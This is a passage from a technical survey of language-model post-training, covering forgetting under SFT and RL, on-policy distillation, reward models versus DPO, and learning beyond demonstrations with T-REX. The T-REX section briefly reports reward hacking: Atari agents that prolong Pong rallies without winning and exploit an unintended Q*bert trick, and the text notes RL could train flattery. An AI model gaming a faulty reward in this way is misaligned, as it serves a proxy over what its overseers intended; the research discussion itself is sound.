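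Training a model on a new task often damages its old abilities, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues compared how much forgetting SFT and RL cause. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. They measured the language model's forgetting on six benchmarks unrelated to the training tasks, including tests of common sense, general knowledge and programming. For the robot model, they measured how well it could still open and close drawers.

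Larger updates usually improve performance on the new task more but also do more damage to old abilities, so comparing one run of each method would be unfair. The researchers therefore trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs. The RL runs used GRPO with a reward for success only and no KL penalty. As RL improved performance on the new task, the old abilities hardly changed. SFT reached similar scores on the new task, but the old abilities declined considerably, most of all after training on mathematics. Using 7B and 14B models didn't improve the trade-off for SFT.

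To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues built a small task that they could run hundreds of times. A network saw a handwritten digit and had to name any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct answers to a picture of a 4. The network had also learned to recognise clothing, and the researchers measured forgetting by how much worse it got at that. For SFT, they chose the labels arbitrarily from the correct ones. In one version, they labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1.

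One quantity predicted forgetting under both methods. It is the KL divergence from the original model $\pi_0$ to the trained model $\pi$, averaged over prompts from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x))\big]$$

A curve fitted to this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the digit task ($R^2 = 0.96$) and 71% in the language models. In the digit task, the divergence in the opposite direction explained 93%, and measures of how far the network's parameters had moved explained between 34% and 58%. A developer can compute the first divergence during training without testing any old abilities, which is useful because nobody can list everything a language model can do.

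### The four-way test

RL may keep this divergence small because it trains on the model's own responses or because it penalises the wrong ones. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing the four methods on the chemistry questions, and found that penalties made little difference to forgetting. 1–0 Reinforce, which trains only on the model's own correct answers, behaved much like GRPO, while SimPO, which pushes down wrong answers from another model, behaved much like SFT. GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce, the two on-policy methods, reached the same accuracy as the others with much less divergence from the original model.

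The similarity between GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce is unsurprising, since on-policy penalties don't change the direction of the average update on a prompt. The comparison between SimPO and SFT is more informative because the two have no such equivalence, and SimPO's penalties could have reduced forgetting but did not. However, the comparison covers only one task and one 3B model, and the penalised answers came from another model. Penalising another model's errors may be a poor substitute for penalising the trained model's own.

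### Why on-policy training stays close

Shenfeld and colleagues also prove a theorem for rewards of 1 and 0. A model that samples from its distribution $p$ and keeps only the correct answers ends up with $p$ restricted to those answers and rescaled. Write $S$ for the set of correct answers and $p(S)$ for their total probability. For any distribution $q$ that gives only correct answers,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid S)\big) - \log p(S)$$

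The last term doesn't depend on $q$, so the divergence is smallest when $q$ is exactly the restricted distribution. Of all the ways to be always right, filtering a model's own answers picks the one closest to the model. A policy-gradient step moves the policy towards this filtered distribution, after which the model samples again. Under certain conditions, repeating the two steps leads to

$$\pi^\dagger = \arg\min_{\pi \in P^* \cap \Pi} D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

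where $P^*$ is the set of policies that are always right and $\Pi$ the set that the model can represent.

In the digit task, suppose the original network gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1 when it sees a 4. A network that always answers 0 and one that chooses equally among the five even digits are both always right, but the first has a divergence of $\log 10$ (about 2.3) from the original network and the second $\log 2$ (about 0.7). RL tends towards the second, while SFT learns whatever distribution its labels have.

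The proof of the theorem does not involve penalties. It assumes that the policies a model can represent form a mathematically simple family, which a neural network's policies generally do not. The theorem is also about minimising the divergence in the opposite direction from the one that best predicts forgetting, though in the digit task both directions predicted forgetting almost equally well.

If forgetting depends on distance from the original model, SFT should do as well as RL when its demonstrations are close enough to that model's outputs. Shenfeld and colleagues confirmed this in the digit task. They calculated the correct labels closest to the original network's own answers, and SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than RL. SFT on labels generated by an RL-trained network matched RL. Nobody can calculate the ideal demonstrations for a language model, but SFT on RL-generated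 data can still be compared with RL. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) ran SFT on responses saved from a GRPO run. The model learned slightly less than with GRPO and forgot slightly more.

### Competing explanations of forgetting

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, found the same gap between SFT and RL but explained it differently. They trained a 7B model that handles images and text on seven tasks in a row. After the last task, scores had fallen from their peaks by an average of 10.4 points under SFT and 2.3 points under GRPO. On MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions about images, SFT lowered the score from 52.1 to 40.1, while GRPO raised it to 54.2. GRPO retained the seven tasks about as well without the KL penalty or without step-by-step reasoning, though training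 without the penalty was unstable.

According to Shenfeld and colleagues, an earlier version of Lai and colleagues' paper credited negative examples. The June 2026 version credits selective updates. GRPO skips questions on which all of a model's answers earn the same reward, whereas SFT pushes the model towards the reference answer every time, even when the model already knows the answer or has no chance of producing it. Lai and colleagues describe this explanation as empirically motivated and not proven.

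One of their own results fits it poorly. They removed the questions that the model had failed on every attempt before training. This should have changed little, since GRPO gets no signal from such questions, but forgetting nearly doubled, from 2.3 to 4.5 points. Some of these questions would have become solvable during training, which may account for part of the change. They also gave SFT a learning rate ten times that of RL, so larger steps may explain some of the original gap.

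Chen and colleagues tested the role of the advantage directly by comparing GRPO with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that multiplies each update by the raw reward. With rewards of 1 and 0, REINFORCE never penalises a wrong answer. The table gives the change in percentage points on the new task, followed by the average change on other tasks.

| New task | Model | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
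| Following instructions | Llama 3.1 8B | +25.2 / −27.8 | +17.8 / −7.7 | +18.4 / −3.4 |
| Following instructions | Qwen 2.5 7B | +24.2 / −5.6 | +5.7 / −2.9 | +17.0 / −0.2 |
| General knowledge | Llama 3.1 8B | +11.1 / −38.5 | +8.6 / +0.1 | +14.6 / +0.2 |
| General knowledge | Qwen 2.5 7B | +9.4 / −14.6 | +6.4 / +0.6 | +8.4 / −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | Llama 3.1 8B | +25.5 / −36.4 | +7.5 / +0.8 | +60.4 / +0.5 |
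| Arithmetic puzzles | Qwen 2.5 7B | +10.4 / −29.2 | +11.9 / +0.1 | +29.2 / +0.3 |

On general knowledge and arithmetic, REINFORCE caused as little forgetting as GRPO. On instruction following it caused somewhat more, though still much less than SFT. In one case, SFT on arithmetic puzzles lowered Llama's win rate on a test of ordinary conversation from 41.6% to zero, while after RL it was 42.0%.

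This supports the on-policy explanation, but part of the selective-update account still holds. REINFORCE also makes no update on a question the model always fails, because there is no correct answer to reinforce. This selectivity comes from sampling the model's own answers and doesn't require penalties.

### How fresh the samples have to be

Chen and colleagues also ran SFT on correct answers that the model had written before training began, and the model still forgot a lot. When Llama 3.2 1B learned to follow instructions this way, its divergence from the original was 52.4, against 2.6 for GRPO. By the theorem's reasoning, this method should be nearly ideal, since the model's own filtered answers are the closest correct target. A likely reason for the forgetting is that the dataset held at most five answers to each prompt, and the model went over them twice. It could fit those particular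 answers far more closely than the distribution they came from, and nothing in the fixed data would correct that.

Having the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data removed most of the forgetting, and accuracy on the new task matched or exceeded that of SFT on a stronger model's answers. *TMS* (2026) similarly attributes forgetting to training a changing model on fixed supervision. Samples therefore need to be refreshed as the model changes, but not after every update.

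The link between divergence and forgetting was also weaker in these experiments. The correlation across models, methods and tasks was 0.52. SFT on the model's own old answers sometimes caused more forgetting than SFT on a stronger model's answers, despite a smaller divergence. Chen and colleagues estimated each divergence from only 100 examples, which may explain some of the scatter.

One proposed explanation for why RL forgets less than SFT is that RL can learn a new task by changing only the part of the policy closest to it. RL might be expected to forget more, because it corresponds to the reverse divergence, which lets a policy neglect some good responses. In a simulation with bell curves, RL did forget more when the policy was a single curve that had to move from the old task to the new one. When the policy had a separate curve for each task, RL shifted only the curve nearer the new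 target, while SFT also drew probability away from the old task's curve. A language model that already handles many tasks probably resembles the policy with separate curves. RL also began to forget in the simulation when the new target was far from anything the policy already did.

SFT doesn't always do badly. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes fine-tuning two models on demonstrations from Qwen3-32B. Gemma-3-12B-IT got worse on many more benchmarks than Qwen3-14B-Base, whose behavior was closer to Qwen3-32B's. The fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base outperformed the RL-trained models on difficult science questions unlike its training data.

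### Forgetting little and learning much

These papers disagree about forgetting, and the evidence on that question favours practice on the model's own outputs over penalties. Penalties could still help in other ways. On Chen and colleagues' arithmetic puzzles, Llama gained 60.4 points with GRPO and only 7.5 with REINFORCE, though neither caused forgetting. The two methods push in the same average direction on each prompt, so GRPO's lead must come from less noisy updates and from dividing by the standard deviation, which enlarges the updates on questions the model rarely gets right or rarely gets wrong. Penalties are part of how GRPO reduces the noise, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the lead is due to them.

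Tajwar and colleagues' results suggest the same, as do the experiments in which models trained only on wrong answers kept a wider range of solutions. A method can also avoid forgetting by learning little. In Lai and colleagues' experiments, the model's score on questions about pathology images started at 21.8 and finished the sequence at 41.3 with GRPO and 62.2 with SFT. Most of the knowledge the model needed was in the reference answers, and GRPO could not reinforce answers the model never gave.

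### Correcting a model's outputs without a reward

On-policy distillation uses the model's own responses but replaces the reward with a teacher, usually a stronger model. The student writes a response, and the teacher then reads it and gives, at each position, its own probabilities for the next token. In a common form, the loss is the reverse divergence between the two, summed over the positions in the student's response:

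$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

This is close to DAgger, with the teacher as the expert and the unfinished response as the situation. Distillation also locates errors. In the problem about Betty's wallet, a student might leave out the parents' gift and answer $20. GRPO gives every token of that solution the same negative weight. In distillation, the weight on a token is roughly the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. The weight is zero if both give a token a probability of 0.9, but about −4.1 if the student gives 0.6 to the token that begins the mistaken line and the teacher gives it 0.01. Setlur and colleagues had to sample many continuations to find the faulty step, whereas a teacher can mark it in one pass over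 the solution.

Because of the negative weight, on-policy distillation still uses penalties, but it doesn't need a single score for the whole response. It also depends on the teacher giving sensible feedback on text it would never have generated itself.

In self-distillation, the same model is both teacher and student, but only the teacher's prompt includes extra information, such as a worked solution. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) describes it as an on-policy alternative to RL that is gaining recognition as a way to use outside demonstrations. The student still practises on its own text, and the teacher uses the demonstration to judge that text.

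Other methods from 2026 make the demonstrations more like the model's own writing before ordinary SFT. *Finetuning with Sampling* uses sampling to turn outside data into text that the model might have written. *Towards On-Policy SFT* (2026) reports that rewriting the data to match the model's distribution reduced forgetting on general reasoning tests. On a smaller budget, its full method also outperformed several methods that learn from a fixed set of the model's own responses, including some that used rejected ones. No change to the SFT procedure alone eliminated forgetting when the data differed greatly from what the model would write.

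A harder case is a skill the model lacks entirely. *ReDraft, Don't Just Distill* (2026), which covers models for images and text, observes that SFT can teach such a skill but causes forgetting, while RL causes little forgetting but can't begin to teach the skill because no attempt succeeds. Its method has the model revise its own failed response using a reference answer, then train on the revision if a check confirms it is correct. The revision is mostly in the model's own words but contains something the model couldn't have produced unaided.

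## If the reward comes from the same data, how can it add anything?

In preference training, RL usually takes its scores from a reward model already trained on a fixed set of comparisons, whereas DPO trains the policy on those comparisons directly. In most published tests, RL with a reward model produces better models than DPO. Swamy and colleagues point out that training a reward model first should not help, because the reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from.

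### The data processing argument

The puzzle rests on a theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, which says that processing data cannot add information about their source. Write $J$ for the judges' preferences, $D$ for the comparisons they made and $\hat r$ for the reward model fitted to those comparisons. Then

$$I(J;\hat r) \le I(J;D)$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how many bits one quantity reveals about another. The reward model may lose some of what the comparisons reveal about the judges, but it can't add to it.

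Sampling from the policy adds no new human judgement either, even if we sample a million responses. The policy generates them without input from the judges, and the reward model scores them using only what it learned from $D$.

### When both routes reach the same policy

Swamy and colleagues prove that under idealised conditions the two routes produce the same policy. The simplest version has no reference model, and RL maximises the average reward plus the policy's entropy. The crucial assumption is that the functions the reward model can represent are exactly the log-probabilities of the possible policies.

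Fitting the reward model then minimizes the same loss over the same set of functions as direct training, so both find the same function. This means $\hat r = \log \hat\pi$, where $\hat\pi$ is the policy that direct training would have produced. RL with an entropy bonus gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{\hat r}$, which equals $\hat\pi$. For example, if direct training ends with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for three answers, the reward model gives them scores of −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30. The best policy for those scores has the same three probabilities.

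The same holds for DPO and RL with a KL penalty, as long as the policy can also represent the best possible solutions to the direct-training loss, with and without the reference model. Both results assume training finds the exact optimum. They don't depend on the number of comparisons or on which responses the comparisons cover.

A further theorem concerns demonstrations. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) turns each demonstration into a comparison by treating it as the preferred response and the model's own sample as the rejected one. In a linear version, which gives every pair the same weight, the expected update is identical to that of SFT. The push away from the model's samples averages out to zero, because it amounts to RL with the same reward for every response:

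$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

This needs no assumption about what the model can express. It doesn't cover the logistic loss that DPO uses.

### A controlled comparison

Swamy and colleagues then tested whether the two routes perform equally well in practice. They trained Pythia models to summarise forum posts and tried to make the source of the training pairs the only difference between the routes. The reward model started from the same SFT model as the policy, learned from the same human comparisons and had only one extra layer, which produced the score.

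They used online DPO for the two-stage route. The policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked summaries as a pair. Ordinary DPO used the human comparisons, with the same loss and settings. The table shows the percentage of the time GPT-4o preferred a model's summary to one written by a person.

| Training | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
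|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| DPO on human comparisons | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| The same, two passes through the data | 52.2 | – |
| Online DPO, starting from the SFT model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO, starting from the DPO model | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Online DPO starting from the SFT model beat DPO by about six points at both model sizes, with the same number of training steps. Starting online DPO from the finished DPO model raised the smaller model's score by almost ten points with no new human judgements, while a second pass through the human comparisons added only 2.5.

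### Explanations that fall short

One explanation is that feedback on a policy's own samples is inherently more useful. Swamy and colleagues object that this doesn't identify a mechanism, since the labels come from a reward model trained on the original data. In principle, a developer could compute the best policy for a given reward model without sampling.

Another explanation is that ordinary DPO fails to keep the policy close to the reference model on responses outside the dataset. This probably contributes to the gap, but earlier studies found that adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO only narrowed it.

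Extra samples might also make the optimum easier to find, even if they are redundant. A Sudoku puzzle is easier with more numbers filled in, though the original ones already determine the solution. To test this, the researchers nearly tripled the number of posts that the policy summarised for online DPO, but the win rate hardly changed.

The human comparisons covered summaries from many different models, so the researchers tested whether reward models simply make better use of varied data. They built a narrower dataset from the SFT model's summaries alone, with GPT-4o as the judge, and online DPO still improved on the DPO model.

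The last existing explanation is that reward models generalize better to unfamiliar responses. The experiments supported this, since selecting the best of many sampled summaries with a reward model gave better results than selecting with a policy's log-probabilities. But the reward model was also more accurate on held-out comparisons from the original dataset, so unfamiliarity can't fully explain its advantage.

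### Judging can be simpler than writing

Swamy and colleagues favour a sixth explanation, the generation-verification gap, meaning that judging a response is simpler than producing a good one. Suppose the task is to write a four-digit code whose digits add up to 20. A judge only has to add the digits and check whether the total is 20.

A policy writes one digit at a time, so it has to avoid beginnings that can't lead to a correct code. After 0 and 1 it has already failed, because the remaining two digits can't add up to 19. There are 633 correct codes. To give them all the same probability, the policy must start with 9 10.9% of the time and with 0 5.7% of the time, and the probabilities for each later digit must depend on the digits before it. The rule determines all these probabilities but is much shorter than a list of them.

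According to this hypothesis, neural networks need fewer examples to learn simple functions than complex ones. A reward model might therefore learn the rule about the digits from a modest number of comparisons. RL then finds the optimal policy under that rule, including for codes that begin with 73, even if no comparison contained one. Direct training searches among all policies, most of which are not optimal for any simple rule, so it may fit the same comparisons without handling those codes correctly.

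The data processing inequality still holds. It limits how much information the data contain about the judges, but the hypothesis is about how much of that information a learner can use. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) makes this distinction for any learner with limited computing power. By the usual definitions, a deterministic calculation can't create information, yet mathematicians learn new things by reasoning from axioms, and AlphaZero learned sophisticated strategies by playing against itself.

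Swamy and colleagues also prove that direct training would match the two-stage route if it searched only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards. The proof assumes that the policy can represent the optimum for the fitted reward and that the resulting policy's implicit reward is also simple. The only known convenient way to impose that restriction is to fit a reward model and run RL.

### Tests of the hypothesis

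If the hypothesis is right, the advantage of online training should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested two such tasks. In the first, the model summarised posts in two words, which takes little planning, and online DPO improved the win rate over DPO by about one percentage point at most. The second replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, which counts how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a reference summary. To predict that score, a reward model would have to encode the reference summary, and a policy that encoded it could output it directly. Online DPO brought no improvement on this task, although a second pass of ordinary DPO helped slightly, so the model still had room to improve.

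There was also evidence from the original task, summarization, that judging is simpler than writing. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of many summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better.

These results fit the hypothesis but don't rule out other explanations. The policy sampled its summaries at a low temperature, which favours the most likely words. Many of its 25 two-word summaries were probably identical, which would leave online DPO with little contrast to learn from, regardless of the task's difficulty. The experiments also covered only one kind of task and fairly small models.

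Evidence against the hypothesis would be a clear advantage for the two-stage route on a task with no gap, or no advantage on a task where judging is plainly easier and data are scarce. The hypothesis also predicts that the advantage vanishes with unlimited comparisons, because they would eventually determine the right probability for every next token. When the researchers varied the share of the comparisons used for training, however, the lead stayed at 10 to 12 points, which is larger than in the table above. They conclude that the dataset is far too small to determine the policy.

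### Can a policy judge what it cannot write?

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that DPO's implicit reward can recognise correct responses before the policy has learned to write them. This rules out a simpler version of the argument, that the implicit reward is a poor judge because the policy must learn to write correct responses first. The implicit reward measures how much training has changed a response's probability, so a policy can rank every correct response above every wrong one by a margin $\delta$ while the total probability of correct responses grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 1$, that factor is about 22,000. If correct responses had a total probability of $10^{-15}$ before training, the policy could rank the responses perfectly and still write only one correct response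 in about 45 billion attempts.

They confirmed this with a task in which a model must find a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known method finds one quickly in every large network. After training on pairs of valid and invalid routes, Pythia-1B's implicit reward ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model. Yet the same policy never wrote a valid route, even for networks it had seen in training.

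Razin and colleagues argue that implicit rewards are usually weaker because they depend on exact wording. If training raises the probability of "Yes" at the start of an answer, it lowers the probability of "Certainly", even though the two mean the same thing. A separate reward model scores the whole response from the language model's internal representation of it, which is similar for both answers.

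In one experiment, a separate reward model and an implicit reward were both trained on four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed. Both learned to rank these responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the separate reward model still ranked perfectly, while the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time. With ordinary preference data, separate reward models also did better on paraphrased or translated responses, but implicit rewards did as well or better when the subject changed from general conversation to mathematics or code.

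This gives another explanation for why the reward model in the summarisation experiments was more accurate on held-out comparisons, so that result is weaker evidence for the generation-verification gap. It doesn't explain the results on two-word summaries and ROUGE-L. The two accounts may also overlap, since a policy is more complicated than a judge partly because it has to divide probability among different wordings of the same answer.

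### What each model can express

The equivalence theorem assumes that the reward model and the policy can express the same functions. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows what happens when either one cannot express its ideal solution, given unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation.

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
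|---|---|---|
| **Policy can express the ideal policy** | Both routes do equally well | DPO does at least as well |
| **Policy cannot** | The two-stage route does at least as well | Either route can win |

When the policy is too limited, RL with a good reward model can still find the best policy available, whereas DPO may find a worse one. Even unlimited data wouldn't remove this advantage of two-stage training, so a lasting advantage would refute Swamy and colleagues' hypothesis only if the policy were flexible enough. When the reward model is too limited, two-stage training loses information that DPO would have used. In small experiments with GPT-2 Large, Shi and colleagues weakened one model or the other by freezing some of its layers, and the results matched these predictions.

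They also prove that a simple reward can reduce the amount of data needed. Suppose the reward depends on $k$ of $d$ features, and there are $n$ comparisons. A method that looks for a reward with few features has an error of the order of $k\log d/n$, while DPO's error is of the order of $d/n$. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, these expressions are about $69/n$ and $1{,}000/n$. DPO can't take advantage of the simple reward because the policy must also account for how each token affects what comes later, as with the digits of the code. The proof uses a task with only two tokens, and the method with the lowest error is hard to compute. A practical alternative has an error of the order of $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, so it needs more data before its advantage appears.

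### Fresh judgements are different

The puzzle arises only when every score comes from the old comparisons. If a person judges the model's new responses, each judgement can reveal something about $J$ that was not in $D$. Running the model's code to check whether it works also adds information that the demonstrations may lack.

A check against a stored answer is an intermediate case. If the answer to a problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, it contains at most 10 bits of information, and scoring thousands of attempts can't extract more than that. But the scored attempts can show which of the model's ways of reasoning lead to the right number.

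### How many bits does a reward provide?

Even a fresh judgement provides far less information than a demonstration. *LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman et al., Thinking Machines, 2025) estimates the difference. A pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit per rollout, and it reaches that maximum only when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1%, the average is 0.08 bits. Text contains roughly one bit per token for a typical language model, so a 500-token demonstration may contain about 500 bits.

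The limit follows from the form of the update, which is the advantage $A$ multiplied by $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. The gradient depends on the policy and the response it happened to write, but not on the reward function $R$. Only the advantage depends on $R$, so the data processing inequality gives

$$I(\text{update};R) \le H(A)$$

where $H(A)$ is the entropy of the advantage. A score from 1 to 10 has an entropy of at most 3.3 bits. By the same reasoning, a judge's choice between two responses provides at most one bit, like a pass-or-fail reward.

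Thinking Machines tested whether a small LoRA (low-rank adaptation) has enough room for what RL teaches. LoRA leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The RL run used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which provided at most about 320,000 bits. The smallest possible LoRA for Llama 3.1 8B has about three million parameters, which should be more than enough to hold that information. Training it worked as well as training all eight billion of the model's parameters. In SFT, small LoRAs fell behind when the dataset was too large for them. By the same count, the entire RL run of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with 5.3 million rollouts, provided at most 5.3 million bits, or about two-thirds of a megabyte.

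These figures are upper limits, and the one for demonstrations is especially loose because it counts the information needed to memorise them word for word. The one-bit limit depends on the training method. A teacher that scores every token of a response, as in on-policy distillation, can supply much more than one bit.

A reward can carry fewer bits than a demonstration and still carry the ones that matter. Most of the 500 bits in an honest review of a poem concern its wording and length, while the bits in a reward concern only which responses are good. Thinking Machines describe these bits as identifying one reward function among the possible ones, and 20 bits are enough to pick one out of a million. If a pretrained model can already write both honest and flattering reviews, it mainly needs to learn which kind to write, and a few well-chosen judgements might be enough to teach it that. If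 it can't yet write an honest review, a demonstration has to provide the information it lacks.

### SFT also learns a reward

The contrast between learning from examples and learning from rewards is less sharp than it seems. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that SFT is a special case of inverse Q-learning, a method that infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour. The proof assumes that rewards count equally whether they come early or late in a response, and that the method puts no extra penalty on complicated rewards. With $s_t$ for the prompt and the text before token $y_t$, the trained policy satisfies

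$$\log \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_t \mid s_t) = r(s_t,y_t) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $r$ is the inferred reward for the token and $V$ measures how promising the text is at each point. Over a whole response, the $V$ terms cancel except for one that depends only on the prompt. The response's log-probability is therefore its total reward minus a constant.

Log-probabilities are never positive, so using them directly as rewards would favour short responses. Li and colleagues instead reward each token by how much its log-probability rose during the second half of SFT. A token whose probability rose from 0.2 to 0.4 gets a reward of 0.69, and one whose probability fell from 0.2 to 0.05 gets −1.39. In one test, they changed a worked answer about overtime pay so that it multiplied by 2.2 instead of 1.2. The wrong digit received a low reward, while the rewards for most other tokens hardly changed.

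They then ran RL with this reward on four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, using the same 100,000 prompts as in SFT. The resulting models beat the SFT models on instruction-following tests, even though the reward came entirely from SFT. This is the same puzzle as before, but with demonstrations instead of comparisons. Part of the gain may come from pushing the policy further in the direction SFT was already moving it, since that is what the reward measures.

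Any policy is optimal for some reward, because its own log-probabilities can be used as the reward, as in the equivalence theorem, so having a reward does not in itself distinguish RL from SFT. They differ in how simple the reward is, whether the model is trained on its own responses scored by that reward, and whether anyone has judged the responses the model actually writes. A reward inferred from demonstrations can penalize an arithmetic error because pretraining and the examples both contain a lot of correct arithmetic. If neither shows whether the assistant should flatter a poet, the inferred reward for flattery is a guess, and RL will train the model to act on it.

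## Can feedback carry a model past its demonstrators?

SFT reaches its lowest loss when the model's responses follow the same distribution as the demonstrations. If 10% of the reviews in the data contain a factual error, a model that imitates them perfectly will make one in 10% of its own reviews. Using a larger model or training for longer only brings the error rate closer to 10%.

The first of two partial exceptions is averaging. Suppose 60% of writers answer a factual question correctly and the rest give many different wrong answers. A model that imitates them faithfully is right 60% of the time, but it is right every time if the developer has it always give its most probable answer. This works only if the errors differ from writer to writer. If 60% of writers praise a dull poem, the model will praise it every time.

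The second is selection. A developer who keeps only the best tenth of the demonstrations gives the model a better target than the average writer's work. But somebody has to judge which demonstrations are best, so selection already uses comparative feedback. The target also still contains nothing better than the best example in the data.

### Learning from ranked failures

Rankings can also show in which direction improvement lies. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, tested this with a method called T-REX, mainly on Atari video games. For each game they took 12 recordings from a partly trained agent at different stages of its training and ranked them by score. A neural network $\hat r$ then learned to give each moment $s$ of play a reward, such that better recordings earned more in total:

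$$P(\tau_2 \text{ is better than } \tau_1) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{s \in \tau_2} \hat r(s) - \sum_{s \in \tau_1} \hat r(s)\Big)$$

Here $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are two recordings, or clips from them. This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with total rewards as the scores. The network's input was the screen with the score and the number of lives masked. A new agent then trained for 50 million frames to maximise the learned reward.

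Suppose three recordings of Breakout, a game about breaking bricks with a ball, end with 5, 10 and 15 broken bricks. An imitator that copies all three aims at about 10. A reward that explains the ranking might give a point per brick, and an agent that maximises it has no reason to stop at 15. The scores were as follows, with BCO, an imitation method, for comparison:

| Game | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | BCO | T-REX |
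|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 686 | 1,332 | 568 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 14.5 | 32 | 13 | 221 |
| Enduro | 39.8 | 84 | 8 | 587 |
| Hero | 6,742 | 13,235 | 2,167 | 0 |
| Pong | −15.6 | −6 | −21 | −2 |
| Q*bert | 627 | 800 | 150 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 373 | 600 | 0 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 333 | 600 | 88 | 1,033 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled its score in four. BCO scored below the average demonstration in all eight. GAIL, which infers a reward from unranked demonstrations, did so in every game except Space Invaders. GAIL's agent also practises, so practice alone doesn't explain why T-REX did better. But GAIL is a weak control because it does badly on Atari games even with good demonstrations.

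### When the extrapolation goes wrong

A ranking of recordings provides evidence only about the range of behaviour they cover. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long rallies, probably because the better recordings lasted longer, and the agent learned to prolong games without winning them. In Hero, a more complex game, the agent never scored a point. With one set of demonstrations for a simulated four-legged robot, the learned reward tracked real progress poorly, and the trained robot did worse than the best demonstration.

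Even the most impressive score, on Q*bert, was partly an accident. The learned reward matched the true score poorly, but the agent happened to find a repeatable trick, absent from the demonstrations, of luring an enemy off the edge of the board. An agent that optimises a faulty reward can just as easily find a harmful behaviour.

The rankings don't have to be perfect. In tests on another simulated robot, T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15% of pairs. When crowdworkers ranked the Atari recordings, between 63% and 88% of their rankings were correct, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. With recordings of human beginners, it beat the best player in three of the five games.

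### Better summaries than the references

Language models soon gave a similar result. In 2020, Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarise Reddit posts. Judges preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained with RL on human comparisons, to the human-written references 61% of the time. A model about ten times as large, trained only to imitate the references, beat them 43% of the time. The references were short summaries that people had added to their own posts, so the models were compared with casual writers rather than professional editors. Swamy and colleagues' later experiments with summaries followed the same pattern.

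InstructGPT extended the method to general requests in 2022. OpenAI's labellers preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of an SFT model of the same size about 73% of the time. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large. Both comparisons were between models, so they show that feedback improved on imitation, but not that InstructGPT wrote better than its demonstrators.

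Both projects built on abilities the model already had. A model trained on a large part of the internet can already write a clear summary some of the time, and the comparisons made such summaries more frequent.

### Waiting for a rare success

RL can reinforce a good response only after the model has produced it. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, each batch contained eight answers to each of 1,024 problems, or 8,192 answers in total. A behaviour with a probability of one in a hundred would appear about 82 times per batch, and one with a probability of one in a million would appear, on average, once in 122 batches. If only one problem requires the rarer behaviour, the model would have to go through the dataset 125,000 times before one success was likely.

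We therefore need to distinguish two kinds of improvement. Suppose RL raises the probability of a correct answer to 90% on two problems. On the first, the model started at 1%, so a user could already have found the answer by sampling a few hundred times. On the second, it started at one in a billion, so even 1,024 attempts would have had only about a one-in-a-million chance of producing the answer. The user ends up with the same reliability on both problems, but only the second answer was out of practical reach before. Since a language model gives almost every text some tiny probability, "could not produce before" has to mean "could not produce within a realistic number of attempts".

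### The case that RL only sharpens

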